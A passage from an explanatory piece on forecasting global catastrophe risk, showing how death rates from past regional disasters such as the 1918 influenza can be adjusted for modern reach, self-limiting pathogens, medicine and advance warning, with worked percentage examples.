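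Worldwide reach could also make a disaster deadlier. When one region loses power or food, others can send generators, grain and doctors. If every region had the same emergency, none could spare this help. The death rate from a past regional disaster would then underestimate the death rate from a global one, and even the 36% in the example would be too low.

The adjustment for reach depends on how much of the world a past event could already reach. Multiplying the epidemic's 10% by 3.6 made sense because reach rose from 25% to 90%. The 1918 influenza could already reach almost everyone, so its world share needs no adjustment for reach. Applying the same multiplier to every historical disaster would exaggerate the danger from those that were already global.

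### Why old regional shares may be too high

Going from 10% to 36% requires assuming that the disease would be as deadly in new places as in old ones. But a disease's deadliness and its reach are related, as the measles epidemic on isolated Rotuma showed. A famous regional share may also come from one of the worst-hit places.

A very deadly pathogen can limit its own spread. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* explains that a new disease rarely wipes out a species, because it runs out of hosts. Exceptions include pathogens that survive for a long time outside the body or live harmlessly in another species. This argument doesn't apply to a software fault or a hostile AI system, since neither needs living hosts to spread.

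Defences have also changed. Antibiotics can now cure most cases of plague if treatment starts early, and people who learn of a disaster elsewhere have time to protect themselves, as American Samoa did in 1918. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before any event could kill 10% of humanity. Several teams in the 2022 tournament thought killing even that many people would be very difficult, because people would do everything they could to stay alive.

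A warning can lower the total considerably. If the disease in the example killed 40% of the first quarter of humanity it reached, but only 10% of the remaining 65%, the world share would be:

**(40% × 25%) + (10% × 65%) = 16.5%**

That is less than half of 36%, but well above the 10% threshold. A warning would help much less against a cause that reached everyone at the same time.

Adjusting reach is easier to justify than keeping the old death rate. Because of trade, travel and software networks, there is little doubt that many causes could now reach most of humanity, but a forecaster would need separate evidence to assume a 40% death rate among people with modern medicine and advance warning. For an engineered pandemic, a forecaster might assume 90% reach and try death rates from 5% to 20% among those exposed, which would mean that between 4.5% and 18% of the world's population died. Whether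 the pandemic counted as a global catastrophe would then depend mainly on how deadly it was to the people it reached.
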